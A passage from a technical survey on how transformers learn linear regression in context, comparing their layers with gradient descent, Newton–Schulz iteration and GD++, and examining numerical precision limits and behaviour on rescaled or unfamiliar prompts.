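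The pattern holds under several changes to the experiment. A 24-layer network and a network trained with label noise also converge faster than gradient descent. Fu and colleagues compared the network trained with label noise to Newton–Schulz iteration on XᵀX + λI. A network with one head per layer starts more slowly. Its best match rises from 1 iteration at layer 3 to about 20 at layer 12, or roughly two per layer, so the figure of three depends on the architecture. The exponential relation to gradient descent also appears, though with lower similarities, when the labels come from a small neural network instead of a linear function, a case that Newton–Schulz iteration on XᵀX cannot fully explain.

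### Ill-conditioned inputs

The number of steps gradient descent needs grows in proportion to κ, so badly conditioned inputs make it easier to distinguish from Newton's method. Fu and colleagues drew inputs with variance 100 in half of the directions and 1 in the other half, and chose new directions for every prompt. The covariance therefore had κ = 100, and no single preconditioner stored in the network's weights could suit all prompts. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps to converge, but the 12-layer network performed about as well as 21 Newton iterations.

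This is strong evidence against one plain gradient step per layer, but the figure of 21 iterations should be interpreted cautiously. The last layer also best matches 21 iterations on the original, well-conditioned inputs, although Newton–Schulz iteration from αS should need about a dozen more iterations on the harder inputs to get equally close to least squares. In both experiments, the similarity to all the late layers drops after 21 or 22 Newton iterations, probably because rounding errors begin to spoil the iteration. If so, the best match could hardly be higher than 21 for any network. The network does get less far on the harder inputs, where the similarity between its final weights and those of Newton's method peaks at 0.935, compared with 0.974 on the original inputs.

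### LSTMs as a contrast

Fu and colleagues also trained a ten-layer LSTM on the same problems. An LSTM is an older type of network that reads tokens one at a time and has a fixed-size memory. In the same measurements, a readout from its first layer was as accurate as one from its last, so the LSTM, unlike the Transformer, showed no sign of iterating over layers.

The LSTM's errors were most similar to those of online gradient descent, which takes one step on each new example and never returns to it. The similarity was 0.954, compared with 0.920 for Newton's method. The transformer's similarity to online gradient descent was only 0.806. Fu and colleagues also showed each model 20 examples and then repeated one of them as the query. The LSTM was more accurate on recent examples than on old ones, as online gradient descent is.

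The LSTM's average error was close to that of five Newton iterations, but unlike the LSTM, those iterations treat old and recent examples alike. Methods with similar errors can therefore work quite differently, which is also a problem for comparing transformer layers with Newton's method.

### What the similarities can show

A high error similarity is easy to reach, even when the weights are unrelated. The first two layers of the main network have an error similarity of 0.92 with one Newton iteration, but their weight similarity is zero, and these layers contain no usable estimate of w. A predictor that always outputs zero has the error vector −y, and one Newton iteration that changes the predictions only slightly from zero also has errors close to −y. With ill-conditioned inputs, the same two layers have an error similarity of 0.99 with one gradient step, but their weight similarity is again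 almost zero.

From layer 6 onwards, gradient descent with its best number of steps matches the network's weights slightly better than Newton's method does, for example 0.959 against 0.954 at layer 6 and 0.978 against 0.974 at layer 12. The argument for a second-order method therefore depends on the spacing of the best matches, and hardly at all on how close they are.

The spacing could in turn owe something to the retrained readouts. A readout is only linear, but it can combine several quantities that a layer happens to store. Suppose a network takes plain gradient steps of size 0.25 on the two-point prompt and keeps its last two predictions for the query (1, 1), which are 1.25 and 1.4375 after two steps. A readout could then output

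4·1.4375 − 3·1.25 = 2,

which is exactly the least-squares prediction. The combination works for every query on this prompt, though not for prompts with other eigenvalues. Training a readout on the labels rewards such combinations, even if the network itself never forms them.

This effect is too small to explain the whole result. Any combination of k gradient steps is a polynomial method of degree k, and the best of these, Chebyshev iteration, matches at most on the order of k² plain steps. For nine layers with one gradient step each, that is about 80 steps, but layer 9 matches at least 900. The layers must do something faster than plain gradient descent, but the readouts make it uncertain how much faster.

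### Many methods fit the pattern

Fu and colleagues found a similar straight line, from layer 6 to layer 11, when they compared the layers with the steps of BFGS, a method that estimates the inverse of XᵀX from successive gradients. Because the layers line up with both BFGS and Newton–Schulz iteration, Fu and colleagues claim only that the transformer approximates some second-order method, meaning one that corrects for the curvature of the loss.

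The number of conjugate gradient steps needed to match a layer, on the other hand, roughly doubled with each layer, and Fu and colleagues count this as further evidence for second-order information. The contrast with BFGS is less clear than it looks, because on a squared-error loss BFGS takes exactly the same steps as conjugate gradients if it starts from the identity matrix and every step has the best possible length. The two comparisons can therefore differ only because of the step sizes, the starting matrix or rounding. Rounding matters for the later layers, since conjugate gradients would finish within 20 steps in exact arithmetic, and the best matches for layers 8 and 9 take more than 20.

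The trained network also cannot be following Fu and colleagues' construction, which performs one Newton iteration per layer and needs eight further layers. With twelve layers, the construction could perform only four iterations, while the trained network matches about twenty. The construction also uses the labels only in its last five layers, so its middle layers would contain nothing that depends on the labels for a readout to use. In the trained network, readouts give useful predictions from layer 3 onwards.

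The width results also fit GD++ better than Fu and colleagues' construction for Newton's method. They trained 12-layer, one-head networks of different widths and found that widths of 32 and 64 were enough to match least squares in 20 dimensions, while smaller widths were not. They see this as consistent with their construction, whose width is proportional to the dimension d. But the construction stores two vectors, Mx and x, in each token, which takes 40 entries when d = 20. A network of width 32 cannot keep them in separate entries, though it has room for the 21 entries that GD++ needs.

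GD++ also explains the speed better. After k iterations from αS, Newton–Schulz has largely removed the error in directions where the eigenvalue of S is at least about 2^(−k/2) times the largest. Three more iterations extend this range to eigenvalues 2.8 times smaller. While κ is large, one GD++ layer with the cautious setting from Vladymyrov and colleagues' convergence proof reduces κ by a factor of 2.25, equivalent to about 2.3 Newton–Schulz iterations. Trained linear networks use less cautious settings, so a network running GD++ should match roughly three Newton–Schulz iterations per layer. GD++ is therefore a plausible candidate, but this calculation only compares rates, and the real network's softmax, feed-forward layers and causal mask could support other methods with the same rate.

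### Networks trained at different depths

Training a separate network for each depth avoids the readout problem, because each network learns from the start to predict after its last layer. Giannou and colleagues did this in 2024 with linear attention networks of one to six layers, on prompts with 50 examples in 10 dimensions. They compared each network with ordinary Newton–Schulz iteration and its third-order variant, each run for as many steps as the network had layers.

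Giannou and colleagues varied only the query's first coordinate, over the range common in training, and plotted each network's output. The outputs fell between those of the second-order and the third-order iteration. The loss hardly improved beyond four layers, which they attribute to the difficulty of training deeper linear networks.

They attribute the networks' lead over ordinary Newton iteration to the higher powers of S that linear attention can form. This explanation assumes that S is in the input, but the trained networks received examples and had to build S first. Two Newton–Schulz iterations from αS give a prediction of degree 17 in the entries of the prompt, while two layers of linear attention can reach only degree 9. Linear attention first reaches a higher degree at four layers, with 81 against 65 for four iterations. Higher powers therefore cannot explain a lead in the first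 few layers.

A better explanation is that training adapts the networks to typical prompts, while Newton–Schulz iteration starts from a conservatively small multiple of S. With 50 noiseless examples in 10 dimensions and standard Gaussian inputs, the best single attention layer leaves 18% of the squared error, while one Newton–Schulz iteration from S/s_max² leaves roughly 40%. A network can therefore have lower error than Newton's method after the first step without using a higher-order method.

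Giannou and colleagues also trained networks with layer normalization, which lowered the loss and let them use more than six layers. Normalization involves a division, so these networks are no longer limited to computing polynomials. With or without normalization, the output did not continue as a straight line when the varied coordinate left the range seen in training, whereas every Newton iteration gives a prediction that is linear in the query. Among the normalized networks, one with five layers did worse than those with 7, 10 or 12 layers inside the training range but better outside it. If extra layers simply meant extra iterations, the deeper networks should have done better in both cases.

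The networks' early lead over Newton's method was even wider for logistic regression, but much of that lead comes from counting each Newton step as 13 layers.

Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, repeated the comparison with standard softmax transformers, again training a separate network for each depth. Their prompts had 20 examples in 5 dimensions. In the shallower networks, the error fell faster with each added layer than it does with each step of gradient descent, which confirms Fu and colleagues' finding without retrained readouts. But the gains nearly stopped in networks with dozens of layers, and Liu and colleagues conclude that transformers do not learn standard numerical algorithms, either first-order or second-order. The two results are compatible, since Fu and colleagues' evidence for a second-order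 rate also comes from the middle layers. They suggest that once the error is very small, training does little to make later layers run the algorithm precisely.

Separate networks also have a weakness, because a four-layer network learns to give its best answer after four layers and may do so quite differently from the first four layers of a deeper network. The experiments with separate networks show how the best achievable error depends on depth, while Fu and colleagues' readouts show how one network improves from layer to layer. Both show faster progress than gradient descent, which is reassuring because their weaknesses are different.

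### First order or second order

Fu and colleagues support their reading with known lower bounds, which show that methods using only gradients need a number of steps proportional to log(1/ε). The bounds assume that every step uses gradients of the same problem. GD++ changes the inputs in every layer, so its gradients belong to different problems and the bounds don't apply. Vladymyrov and colleagues therefore classify GD++ as a second-order method. In a footnote to a later version of their paper, Fu and colleagues say this result supports their claim.

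The rule that Lutz and colleagues extracted from linear attention networks in 2025 is essentially GD++, but they give two reasons not to call it gradient descent. The first is that gradient descent searches for a set of regression weights, and the training data gives the network no indication that such weights exist. The second is that the rule works mainly to make the data matrix well conditioned, which they liken to a Newton–Schulz loop around a direct prediction.

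Their second reason is stronger because it concerns what the layers do to the data. The first is mostly about how to describe the computation, since a network can carry out gradient descent by updating the labels, without storing regression weights. The first reason would also count against Fu and colleagues' description, because the training data contains no inverse matrices either.

Much of the dispute is therefore about what to call the algorithm. A standard transformer trained on these problems does not take one plain gradient step per layer, and adding a fixed preconditioner would not make that description accurate. Whether it runs something like GD++ or stores an approximate inverse is a factual question, because the two would change the tokens differently. Under GD++, the inputs stored in the tokens should become more evenly spread over all directions from layer to layer. Under Newton–Schulz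 iteration, the tokens should contain Mx, with M approaching the inverse of XᵀX. Fu and colleagues compared only predictions, which cannot distinguish the two. They also considered only iterative algorithms, whereas a few of Hagiwara's small networks appear to compute the solution directly by division.

First-order methods can still emerge in other settings. *Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training* (2026), published in October, studies networks that write out successive estimates of the regression weights as new tokens, as in Huang and colleagues' version of chain of thought. Training first has the network imitate gradient descent, and then replaces this teacher with the true regression weights. In the second stage the network learns the heavy-ball method, a form of gradient descent with momentum:

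wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − η∇L(wₖ) + β(wₖ − wₖ₋₁).

The learned method converges faster than the gradient descent teacher. With well-chosen η and β, heavy-ball needs on the order of √κ·log(1/ε) steps, so its speed is between those of plain gradient descent and Newton's method. The difference from Fu and colleagues' networks is probably because each new token can draw on earlier estimates, while the examples in the prompt do not change. A network that cannot transform its inputs between steps cannot use the shortcut that makes GD++ fast.

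## The limits of numerical precision

The deep networks of Liu and colleagues stopped improving at an error that is small by the standards of statistics but large by those of numerical analysis. Statisticians consider a method accurate if its estimate is close to the best one possible from limited or noisy data. Numerical analysts work on problems that have exact answers, and they consider a method accurate if its only error is rounding error, which occurs because computers store a limited number of digits.

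Take a prompt with 20 examples in 5 dimensions and standard Gaussian inputs. If the labels have noise of variance 0.01, even least squares misses the true answer by a mean squared error of about 0.0036, so a further 10⁻⁸ makes no practical difference. Without noise, the examples determine the regression weights exactly. Single-precision numbers have about seven significant digits, so a method could then get its squared error down to about 10⁻¹⁴. An error of 10⁻⁸ is a million times larger. On the two-point prompt, 10⁻⁸ corresponds to a prediction of 2.0001 instead of 2, and 10⁻¹⁴ to 2.0000001. (Errors in this section are squared unless the text calls them relative errors.)

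Most of the comparisons so far concern statistical accuracy. Garg and colleagues' network had a normalized error of 0.0006 with 40 examples, low enough to show that it had learned to solve the regression. But a program that solved noiseless least squares to only two digits would normally be considered faulty.

### Where standard transformers stall

Liu and colleagues used softmax transformers with up to 64 layers on noiseless prompts whose inputs form a 20 × 5 matrix. The transformers' error fell faster than gradient descent's at first, but levelled off near 10⁻⁸, almost a million times the error that gradient descent eventually reaches.

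The problem can be solved in far fewer than 64 layers. If the matrix has Gaussian entries, κ is typically below 10. At κ = 9, gradient descent with the best fixed step size reaches a relative error of 10⁻⁷ in 73 steps, but GD++ needs only 8 layers if its settings suit the prompt. Although the 8-layer count assumes exact arithmetic and linear attention, it shows that a lack of sequential steps cannot explain the plateau.

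The architecture does not fix the level of the plateau either. *Can Transformers Solve Least Squares to High Precision?*, an earlier workshop paper by Liu, Grogan and colleagues, reported an error of 10⁻⁵, nine orders of magnitude worse than simple algorithms. The later networks were about a thousand times more accurate, but their error still stopped improving well above rounding error.

The transformers did worse in a second test, in which Liu and colleagues made the targets ten times larger without retraining. Least squares and gradient descent from zero are linear in the labels, so their predictions also become ten times larger and their relative accuracy stays the same. The squared error of any such method would rise by a factor of 100. The transformer's rose by a factor of about 10⁸, while gradient descent was hardly affected. So for labels of this size, the network does not closely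 approximate gradient descent or any other method that is linear in the labels. Softmax, layer normalization and the nonlinear functions in the feed-forward layers can all stop predictions from scaling in proportion to the labels, and training did not require the network to preserve this scaling outside the range of the training prompts.

### Copying, linear maps and multiplication

To find the source of the error, Liu and colleagues broke gradient descent and Newton's method down into three operations:

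- Read copies some entries of one token into another.
- Linear applies a fixed matrix to every token.
- Multiply takes two blocks of entries within a token and multiplies them entry by entry.

A gradient step uses Read, Multiply and Linear. Read brings the current weights w and an example (xᵢ, yᵢ) into the same token. Multiply forms the products of their entries, and Linear adds these up and subtracts yᵢ, which gives the error wᵀxᵢ − yᵢ. A second Multiply forms the product of this error and xᵢ, and Linear scales the result by the step size.

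Liu and colleagues then trained transformers on each operation separately. Transformers with two layers learned Read and Linear to an error of about 10⁻⁸, but even those with eight layers only reached about 10⁻⁶ on Multiply. The researchers conclude that softmax attention struggles with precise multiplication, and that this prevents transformers from learning numerical algorithms precisely.

Networks trained on the whole regression problem, however, plateaued at an error of 10⁻⁸, a hundred times lower than the 10⁻⁶ that eight-layer networks reached on multiplication alone. The errors are not strictly comparable, because the regression networks were deeper and the sizes of the numbers may differ between the tasks. An iterative method can also correct earlier mistakes, and a layer that multiplies an already small error may add only a small inaccuracy of its own. Imprecise multiplication is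 therefore a plausible obstacle, but the 10⁻⁶ result does not set a lower limit on the error of a complete network.

### Why softmax attention cannot square exactly

Liu and colleagues also prove that a single layer of softmax attention cannot square its input exactly. Squaring is a special case of multiplication, so the layer cannot multiply exactly either.

We can see why by multiplying every token by t, which makes the values t times as large. The attention weights may change completely, but the output is still an average of the values, so none of its entries can exceed t times the largest entry among the original values. The squares of the inputs grow by a factor of t², so beyond some t the layer's output is too small. Extra heads or a residual connection do not help, because the terms they add grow at most in proportion to t.

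The layer also cannot square exactly on a limited range, such as inputs between 0 and 1. Softmax attention is an analytic function, meaning that a power series describes it around every point, and two analytic functions that agree on any interval agree everywhere. A layer that squared exactly between 0 and 1 would therefore also square exactly for arbitrarily large inputs, which the previous argument rules out.

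Nor would more layers make the result exact. A standard feed-forward layer with ReLU or GeLU grows at most in proportion to its input, and so does any stack of such layers with softmax attention. Linear attention avoids the problem because its output contains products of token entries. So do gated feed-forward layers, which multiply two functions of the same token and are common in recent language models, including the Llama family. With the gate function SiLU(a) = a/(1 + exp(−a)), two hidden units are enough for an exact product:

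SiLU(a)·b − SiLU(−a)·b = ab.

The impossibility of exact squaring therefore applies to the GPT-2-type transformers used in most regression experiments, but not to every current language model.

### How close an approximation can get

These limits are consistent with the universal approximation theorems, which state that for any continuous function, any bounded range of inputs and any tolerance above zero, some network approximates the function to within that tolerance. The network may have to grow as the tolerance shrinks, and the theorems don't guarantee that any single network is exact. *Universal Approximation with Softmax Attention* (2025) proves such a theorem for attention without feed-forward layers. Its construction uses a grid of interpolation points, and the error bound is inversely proportional to their number, so each further decimal digit of guaranteed accuracy takes ten times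 as many points.

Feed-forward layers can do much better. *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks* (2016) approximates x² between 0 and 1 with connected straight segments. It starts from a tent-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, and composes this function with itself. Each further application doubles the number of tents. Subtracting a weighted sum of the resulting functions from x approximates x² with a maximum error of 2^(−2m−2) after m applications. Four applications bring the error below 0.001 (a squared error below 10⁻⁶), and eleven bring it to 6 × 10⁻⁸, about the rounding error of single precision. Products then follow from ab = ((a + b)² − a² − b²)/2.

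In principle, eight layers are therefore enough to multiply far more accurately than Liu and colleagues' eight-layer networks did. For inputs between 0 and 1, a single feed-forward layer with about sixteen ReLU units can compute squares to within 0.001. Wider ranges take more units, and each product takes several squares, but both requirements are modest. The measured error of 10⁻⁶ comes mostly from the weights that training found.

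The approximate constructions from earlier sections are also unaffected, since they come with an error bound or have an error that shrinks as the network grows. Bai and colleagues' construction, for example, predicts within a chosen ε of ridge regression. In *Efficient and Minimax Optimal In-context Nonparametric Regression with Transformers*, the error of the softmax imitation of linear attention falls as a power of the number of examples. But these bounds assume exact arithmetic. When a computer rounds every intermediate number, a method that recovers a signal from a small difference loses digits.

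Akyürek and colleagues' approximate formula for multiplication, which subtracts two GeLU terms from a third, shows how much this can matter. As the network scales its inputs down to make the formula accurate, the difference shrinks with the square of the scale, while the three terms, and with them the rounding errors, shrink only in proportion to the scale. For a = b = 1, a rough calculation in single precision gives the following relative errors:

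| Inputs scaled down to | Error of the formula | Rounding error, up to about |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 0.00015% |
| 0.01 | 0.012% | 0.0015% |
| 0.001 | 0.00012% | 0.015% |

The best compromise is near 0.004, which leaves a relative error of a few parts in 100,000, or about 10⁻⁹ when squared. The formula can be made as accurate as desired in exact arithmetic, but in single precision the error of this version stays well above 10⁻¹⁴. Higher precision or a more elaborate combination of GeLUs would reduce the error.

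### Networks made of polynomials

Liu and colleagues' remedy starts with layers that multiply exactly. They use linear attention and an architecture called BaseConv, which came from work on language models. A BaseConv layer turns the token matrix u into

((uW_gate + b_gate) ⊙ (h ∗ (uW_in + b_in) + b_conv)) W_out + b_out,

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry and ∗ is a convolution along the sequence with a learned filter h. The convolution moves information between tokens, the matrices apply linear maps, and ⊙ supplies the products. If the filter leaves each token in place and both factors equal u, the layer squares every entry exactly, apart from rounding. Such layers are called gated convolutions because the first factor acts as a gate on the second.

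Each BaseConv layer doubles the highest degree of the polynomial it receives. A gradient step contains terms such as (wᵀxᵢ)xᵢ, which have degree three in w and xᵢ, so it needs at least two layers. Liu and colleagues give explicit BaseConv weights for gradient descent and confirm experimentally that the resulting network is precise. Their trained BaseConv networks also learned the three basic operations precisely, but adding the usual feed-forward layers and layer normalization reduced precision.

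*BWLer* (2025) studies multi-layer perceptrons, which have only feed-forward layers, for solving differential equations. Even on a simple one-dimensional interpolation task, networks with around 100,000 weights stalled at a relative error of about 10⁻⁸, although double-precision arithmetic allows about 10⁻¹⁶. Representing the solution by an interpolating polynomial instead made lower errors possible. These perceptrons have no attention layers, so softmax attention cannot be the only cause of such plateaus in neural networks.

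### Noise in training

Replacing softmax attention with BaseConv was not enough to reach high precision when Liu and colleagues trained networks on the whole least-squares problem. They therefore turned to a simpler task, in which the network receives the matrix, the labels and a current estimate of the weights, and has to output the estimate after one gradient step. The architecture can easily represent the exact polynomial for this step, so any remaining error must come from training.

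Liu and colleagues trace the plateau in precision to minibatch noise. Each training step estimates the gradient from a random batch of problems. Late in training, the part of the gradient that all batches share becomes small compared with the part that varies from batch to batch, so successive updates largely cancel. They measured this effect with the cosine similarity between gradients, which predicted when precision would stop improving.

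Noise matters even when the targets have none, although a perfect network would then have a zero gradient on every batch. This is partly because the Adam optimizer divides each update by the recent size of the gradient, so its updates do not automatically shrink as the error falls. If a weight still moves by 10⁻⁴ at every step, it cannot settle on a value that is correct to seven digits. But if the learning rate is lowered too early, the weights stop moving before they reach the right values.

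The training recipe uses a scheduler that adapts the learning rate to the measured agreement between gradients, which strengthens the useful signal. It also averages over training steps, which cancels some of the remaining noise. Liu and colleagues used this recipe to train both gated convolutions and linear attention to perform single gradient steps with error close to rounding error.

Adam may impose a further limit. To avoid dividing by zero, it adds a small constant, usually 10⁻⁸, to the denominator of each update. In *The Precision Wall*, Kyo (2026) studied the recovery of low-rank matrices from measurements that cover some directions much more weakly than others. Adam stalled once the curvature in the weakest directions fell below this constant. Lowering the constant helped only down to about 10⁻⁸, after which oscillations related to the learning rate set the limit. Switching from single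 to double precision did not change where Adam stalled, so ordinary rounding was not responsible. Kyo did not train transformers, but the same mechanism could affect networks that approach an error of 10⁻¹³, because their gradients are also very small.

### Repeating one learned step

When Liu and colleagues applied a learned gradient step repeatedly, the error on complete least-squares problems fell to about 10⁻¹³ (one passage of their paper gives 10⁻¹²), around 100,000 times lower than the standard transformers' error.

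As in Bai and colleagues' ridge construction, small mistakes in each step need not ruin the result. If an exact step multiplies the distance to the solution by q < 1 and the learned step adds an error of at most ε, the distance settles at no more than

ε/(1 − q).

*Executing Causal Structure Learning with Linear-Attention Transformers* (2026) uses this bound to work out how precise a transformer's arithmetic must be to reach a given accuracy. For gradient descent with the best fixed step size, the limit is (κ + 1)ε/2. At κ = 9 this is 5ε, so the final squared error can be up to 25 times that of a single step. If a learned step has a squared error of 10⁻¹⁴, the final squared error would be at most 2.5 × 10⁻¹³, which fits Liu and colleagues' result. At κ = 1,000 the factor could be about 250,000, so a precise step does not guarantee a precise solution on badly conditioned problems.

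The same approach works for the power method, which finds the leading eigenvector of a matrix by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix and rescaling it. *Looped Transformers with Layer Normalization Provably Learn the Power Method* (2026) trains one layer on a single update and then loops that layer. The error falls exponentially with the number of loops, and longer training brings the error curve closer to the exact method's. Here layer normalization helps, because the algorithm itself rescales the vector.

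Learning several steps at once is harder. Liu and colleagues trained networks to output the result of up to four gradient steps directly, and at four steps the error was about 10⁻¹⁰. This is a hundred times smaller than the error of the standard transformers, but the target was the fourth estimate of gradient descent, which is far from the solution at κ = 9. They did not manage to train a network end to end, from examples to solution, at high precision.

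The precise networks were trained to reproduce gradient descent's own estimates, much as in Huang and colleagues' chain-of-thought experiments, and an outer loop controlled how many times the learned step was applied. This limits what the result shows about in-context learning. A network can carry out gradient descent almost exactly, but it is still unknown whether training on labels alone would ever lead to such precision.

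Liu and colleagues' interest in precision comes from scientific computing, and they tried the method on a family of differential equations,

u′(t) = α₁c(t) + α₂u(t) + α₃.

Given several functions c and the corresponding solutions u, the network has to infer the three coefficients α and predict a new solution. Since the equation is linear in the coefficients, this is again a least-squares problem. When the coefficients, the smoothness of c and the starting values were changed, BaseConv with repeated gradient steps generalized better than a standard transformer. Across the paper's experiments, the loss of accuracy on unfamiliar problems was up to 10,000 times smaller. Polynomial layers don't guarantee good generalization, though, because the trained linear attention network diverged on some shifted problems. A tiny unwanted coefficient in a cubic polynomial may be harmless on training data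 but dominate when the inputs are large and the step is repeated.

### What the loss rewards

Even with a suitable architecture and a perfect optimizer, learning more digits may barely lower the training loss. If the labels have noise of variance 0.01, reducing the network's error from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁸ lowers the loss by a tenth of a percent, and reducing it further to 10⁻¹⁴ lowers the loss by one part in a million. Label noise also keeps the gradient noisy, however accurate the network becomes. Hagiwara avoided both effects by using the least-squares prediction as the target.

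Noiseless training removes the floor, so every reduction in error lowers the loss by the same proportion, but the loss is still an average over prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 is so badly conditioned that its error is 10⁻⁴, it adds 10⁻⁸ to the average, as much as all the other prompts together if each has an error of 10⁻⁸. Further training may then mainly reduce errors on these rare, hard prompts, and the typical error may be smaller than an average of 10⁻⁸ suggests. Weighting errors by the difficulty of the prompt, or reporting the median as well as the mean, would reveal the difference.

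The loss also doesn't show whether a model has learned a general algorithm or an approximation that works only for familiar inputs. That difference appeared when the targets were made ten times larger, and more digits of accuracy on the training distribution would not necessarily have removed it.

Architecture, training and loss can each cause a plateau, so a plateau alone isn't enough to identify the cause. For softmax transformers, the evidence that training falls short is stronger than the evidence for a hard architectural limit, since small networks could in principle multiply more accurately than the trained ones did. Starting a softmax network from the weights of an accurate construction and continuing to train it could help separate these explanations. If the network stayed accurate, the usual plateau would be a failure to find such weights, but if its error rose, the optimizer or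 the loss would be moving it away from them. Liu and colleagues' experiments with single gradient steps make a similar distinction for polynomial networks and suggest that training is the cause.

### Precision outside the network

Some later work has obtained precise solvers by extracting the algorithm from the network. In 2025, Lutz and colleagues extracted an update rule from linear attention. The rule matched the trained network only approximately, but when run as an ordinary program it reached errors of 10⁻²⁰ on matrices with condition numbers from 100 to 100,000. They did not test its numerical stability at condition numbers above 10⁸.

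In a follow-up from November 2026, *A Transformer-Derived Iterative Preconditioner*, Lutz, Haris and colleagues trained a softmax network to solve linear systems Xw = y and tracked the matrix XXᵀ through the computation. They found that the network improves the conditioning of the system as it runs. This is the kind of change that a method like GD++ would make to the tokens.

They developed the observation into RAPID, an algorithm for symmetric positive definite matrices that contains no learned components. It differs from GD++ in combining random mixing of the coordinates with sparse local corrections. In tests on synthetic and real problems, it improved the conditioning and reduced the number of conjugate gradient steps needed to reach a given accuracy. For an idealized form of the mixing, Lutz and colleagues prove that RAPID reaches any fixed condition number with an amount of computation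 that grows only logarithmically with the initial condition number. In practice, the conjugate gradient method then computes the remaining digits, so the network's imprecision no longer limits the accuracy of the solution.

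## Behaviour on inputs unlike the training data

The least-squares formula holds for any inputs and labels, so a network that computes it should match it even on prompts that never occur in training. Matching it on typical prompts is weaker evidence, because every well-trained network has to match the best predictor there. Researchers have tested networks outside their training data by rescaling prompts, altering individual examples and limiting the regression problems used in training.

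### What the algorithms themselves predict

Some algorithms also predict poorly on unusual prompts, so a network that fails on them may still be running one of these algorithms. Least squares, ridge regression and one gradient step from zero are all linear in the labels, so multiplying the labels by a constant multiplies their predictions by the same constant.

The methods respond differently to rescaled inputs. Suppose every input of the two-point prompt doubles, including the query, while the true weights stay at (1, 1). The labels become 2 and 4, and the correct answer is 4. Least squares predicts 4. Ridge regression with λ = 1 predicts 3.48, which is closer to the correct answer than before because the penalty is now smaller relative to XᵀX. One gradient step with η = 0.25 predicts 10, eight times its earlier prediction of 1.25, because each term multiplies two inputs and a label, all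 of which have doubled. Further steps of this size would diverge. Newton–Schulz iteration and GD++ also fail on inputs whose norms are too large for their fixed constants. A network that runs an iterative method with constants stored in its weights should therefore handle rescaled labels much better than rescaled inputs.

On longer prompts, least squares stays correct, and ridge regression approaches it because its penalty stays fixed as examples are added. A single gradient descent step with a trained step size still makes predictions that are too small, because the step size was fitted to the training length. Standard transformers are hard to test on longer prompts because GPT-2 style networks learn a separate vector for each position, and training never adjusts the vectors for positions beyond its longest prompt. The experiments below all stay within the training length.

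With all three methods, a single corrupted label can change the prediction by any amount, because changing a label by δ changes the prediction by δ times a factor that depends only on the inputs.

### Rescaled and reshaped prompts

In 2022, Garg and colleagues tested their 20-dimensional network on several kinds of prompts not seen in training. The table gives its errors with 40 examples after rescaling. At the original scale, its error is 0.0006. Least squares has no error in any of these cases.

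| Factor | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression weights rescaled | 0.0012 | 0.0008 | 0.0016 | 0.0278 |
| Inputs rescaled | 0.30 | 0.013 | 0.043 | 0.58 |

Both kinds of rescaling change the labels by the same factor, yet the errors are 16 to 250 times larger when the inputs are rescaled. This rules out exact least squares, but we would expect it from an iterative method with fixed constants.

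Another test used inputs whose variance differed across 20 directions, with the smallest variance 1/400 of the largest. The network did about as well as least squares for the first 10 examples and then stopped improving. An iterative method would do the same if it had too few steps to fit the directions with the smallest variance.

Other tests rule out simpler explanations. Garg and colleagues fixed the sign of each input coordinate across the examples but not in the query, so the query was usually far from every example. With 40 examples, the error rose to 0.004, still far below the error from averaging the labels of the nearest examples. When the query was orthogonal to all the example inputs, the network predicted roughly zero, as the minimum-norm least-squares solution does. With noisy labels, the network's error peaked near 20 examples and then fell, as the error of least squares does.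 Ridge regression with a suitable penalty avoids this peak, but the network was trained on noiseless labels, where a penalty would not have reduced its error.

These tests compare the network's predictions with the right answer, but Von Oswald and colleagues compared their trained linear attention networks with gradient descent and GD++, which they had tuned beforehand. They changed the range of the inputs and the size of the regression weights, and drew inputs from normal, exponential and Laplace distributions. The losses of the network and the algorithm changed in much the same way, although the match was worse for deeper networks. When both do badly on the same inputs, this supports the claim that the network runs the algorithm. Zhang and colleagues found that a single linear attention layer does badly when the input covariance varies from prompt to prompt, even if it was trained on such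 prompts. This also fits the claim, because one step of gradient descent with a fixed preconditioner can't handle these prompts, although least squares handles them easily.

### Boundary values

Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2024), in *Re-examining learning linear functions in context*, tested transformers much further from the training range, on a simpler problem. They trained more than 30 transformers on noiseless lines f(x) = ax + b, which two examples determine. In one experiment, the inputs and coefficients were standard normal during training, and the test coefficients had standard deviation σ. The squared error of a 12-layer network was close to zero up to σ = 2, then rose to 0.3 at σ = 3 and 73.5 at σ = 10. At σ = 10, always answering zero would give an error of 199, and averaging the labels of the three nearest examples would give 4.

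At σ = 3, the error is still only 1.6% of the error from predicting zero. The results therefore hardly conflict with the more optimistic ones of Garg and colleagues, who tested only up to a factor of three.

If inputs and coefficients lie between −5 and 5 in training, the labels lie between −30 and 30. In plots, the predictions of a network trained this way followed the line 9x until they reached about 30, then stayed near 30 for larger inputs. For more extreme functions the predictions became erratic. Naim and colleagues call the limits on the predictions boundary values, and conjecture that the network memorizes the largest and smallest labels from training. They conclude that the networks do not perform linear regression.

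*Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (Naim, Bolte and Asher, 2025) gives a different explanation of the limits. GPT-2 style networks apply layer normalization a final time before the linear readout. This bounds the length of the vector that the readout receives, and so bounds the size of the prediction for every prompt. Least-squares predictions can be arbitrarily large, so any such network must depart from them on some prompts, even if its layers compute the correct regression weights.

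To test whether this limit was masking a correct rule, an otherwise identical network was trained without the final normalization. Training inputs and coefficients were between −1 and 1, and test coefficients were drawn uniformly between −σ and σ.

| Squared error | σ = 1 | σ = 2 | σ = 3 | σ = 5 | σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With final normalization | 0.000009 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 4.29 | 27.06 |
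| Without | 0.0000044 | 0.025 | 0.63 | 5.11 | 35.98 |

The errors are nearly the same, so the network was not merely cutting off correct answers. When the researchers multiplied all the labels in a prompt by a constant, the least-squares predictions grew in proportion, but the predictions of both networks grew by much less. Liu and colleagues also found that a transformer performs much worse than gradient descent on unfamiliar regression targets.

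Naim, Bolte and Asher also divided each prompt's labels by their scale and multiplied the prediction by it, but report that the failure remained. This is puzzling because dividing by σ itself would give ordinary training prompts, and the error at σ = 10 would be only about 0.0009. The remaining failures may therefore come from how they measured each prompt's scale.

Training on a wider range moves the limits outwards but makes the network less accurate on small numbers. Naim and colleagues call this a dilemma between generality and precision. The later paper has the clearest figures. The last column below, calculated from the ranges, is the error at σ = 1 divided by the average squared label in training.

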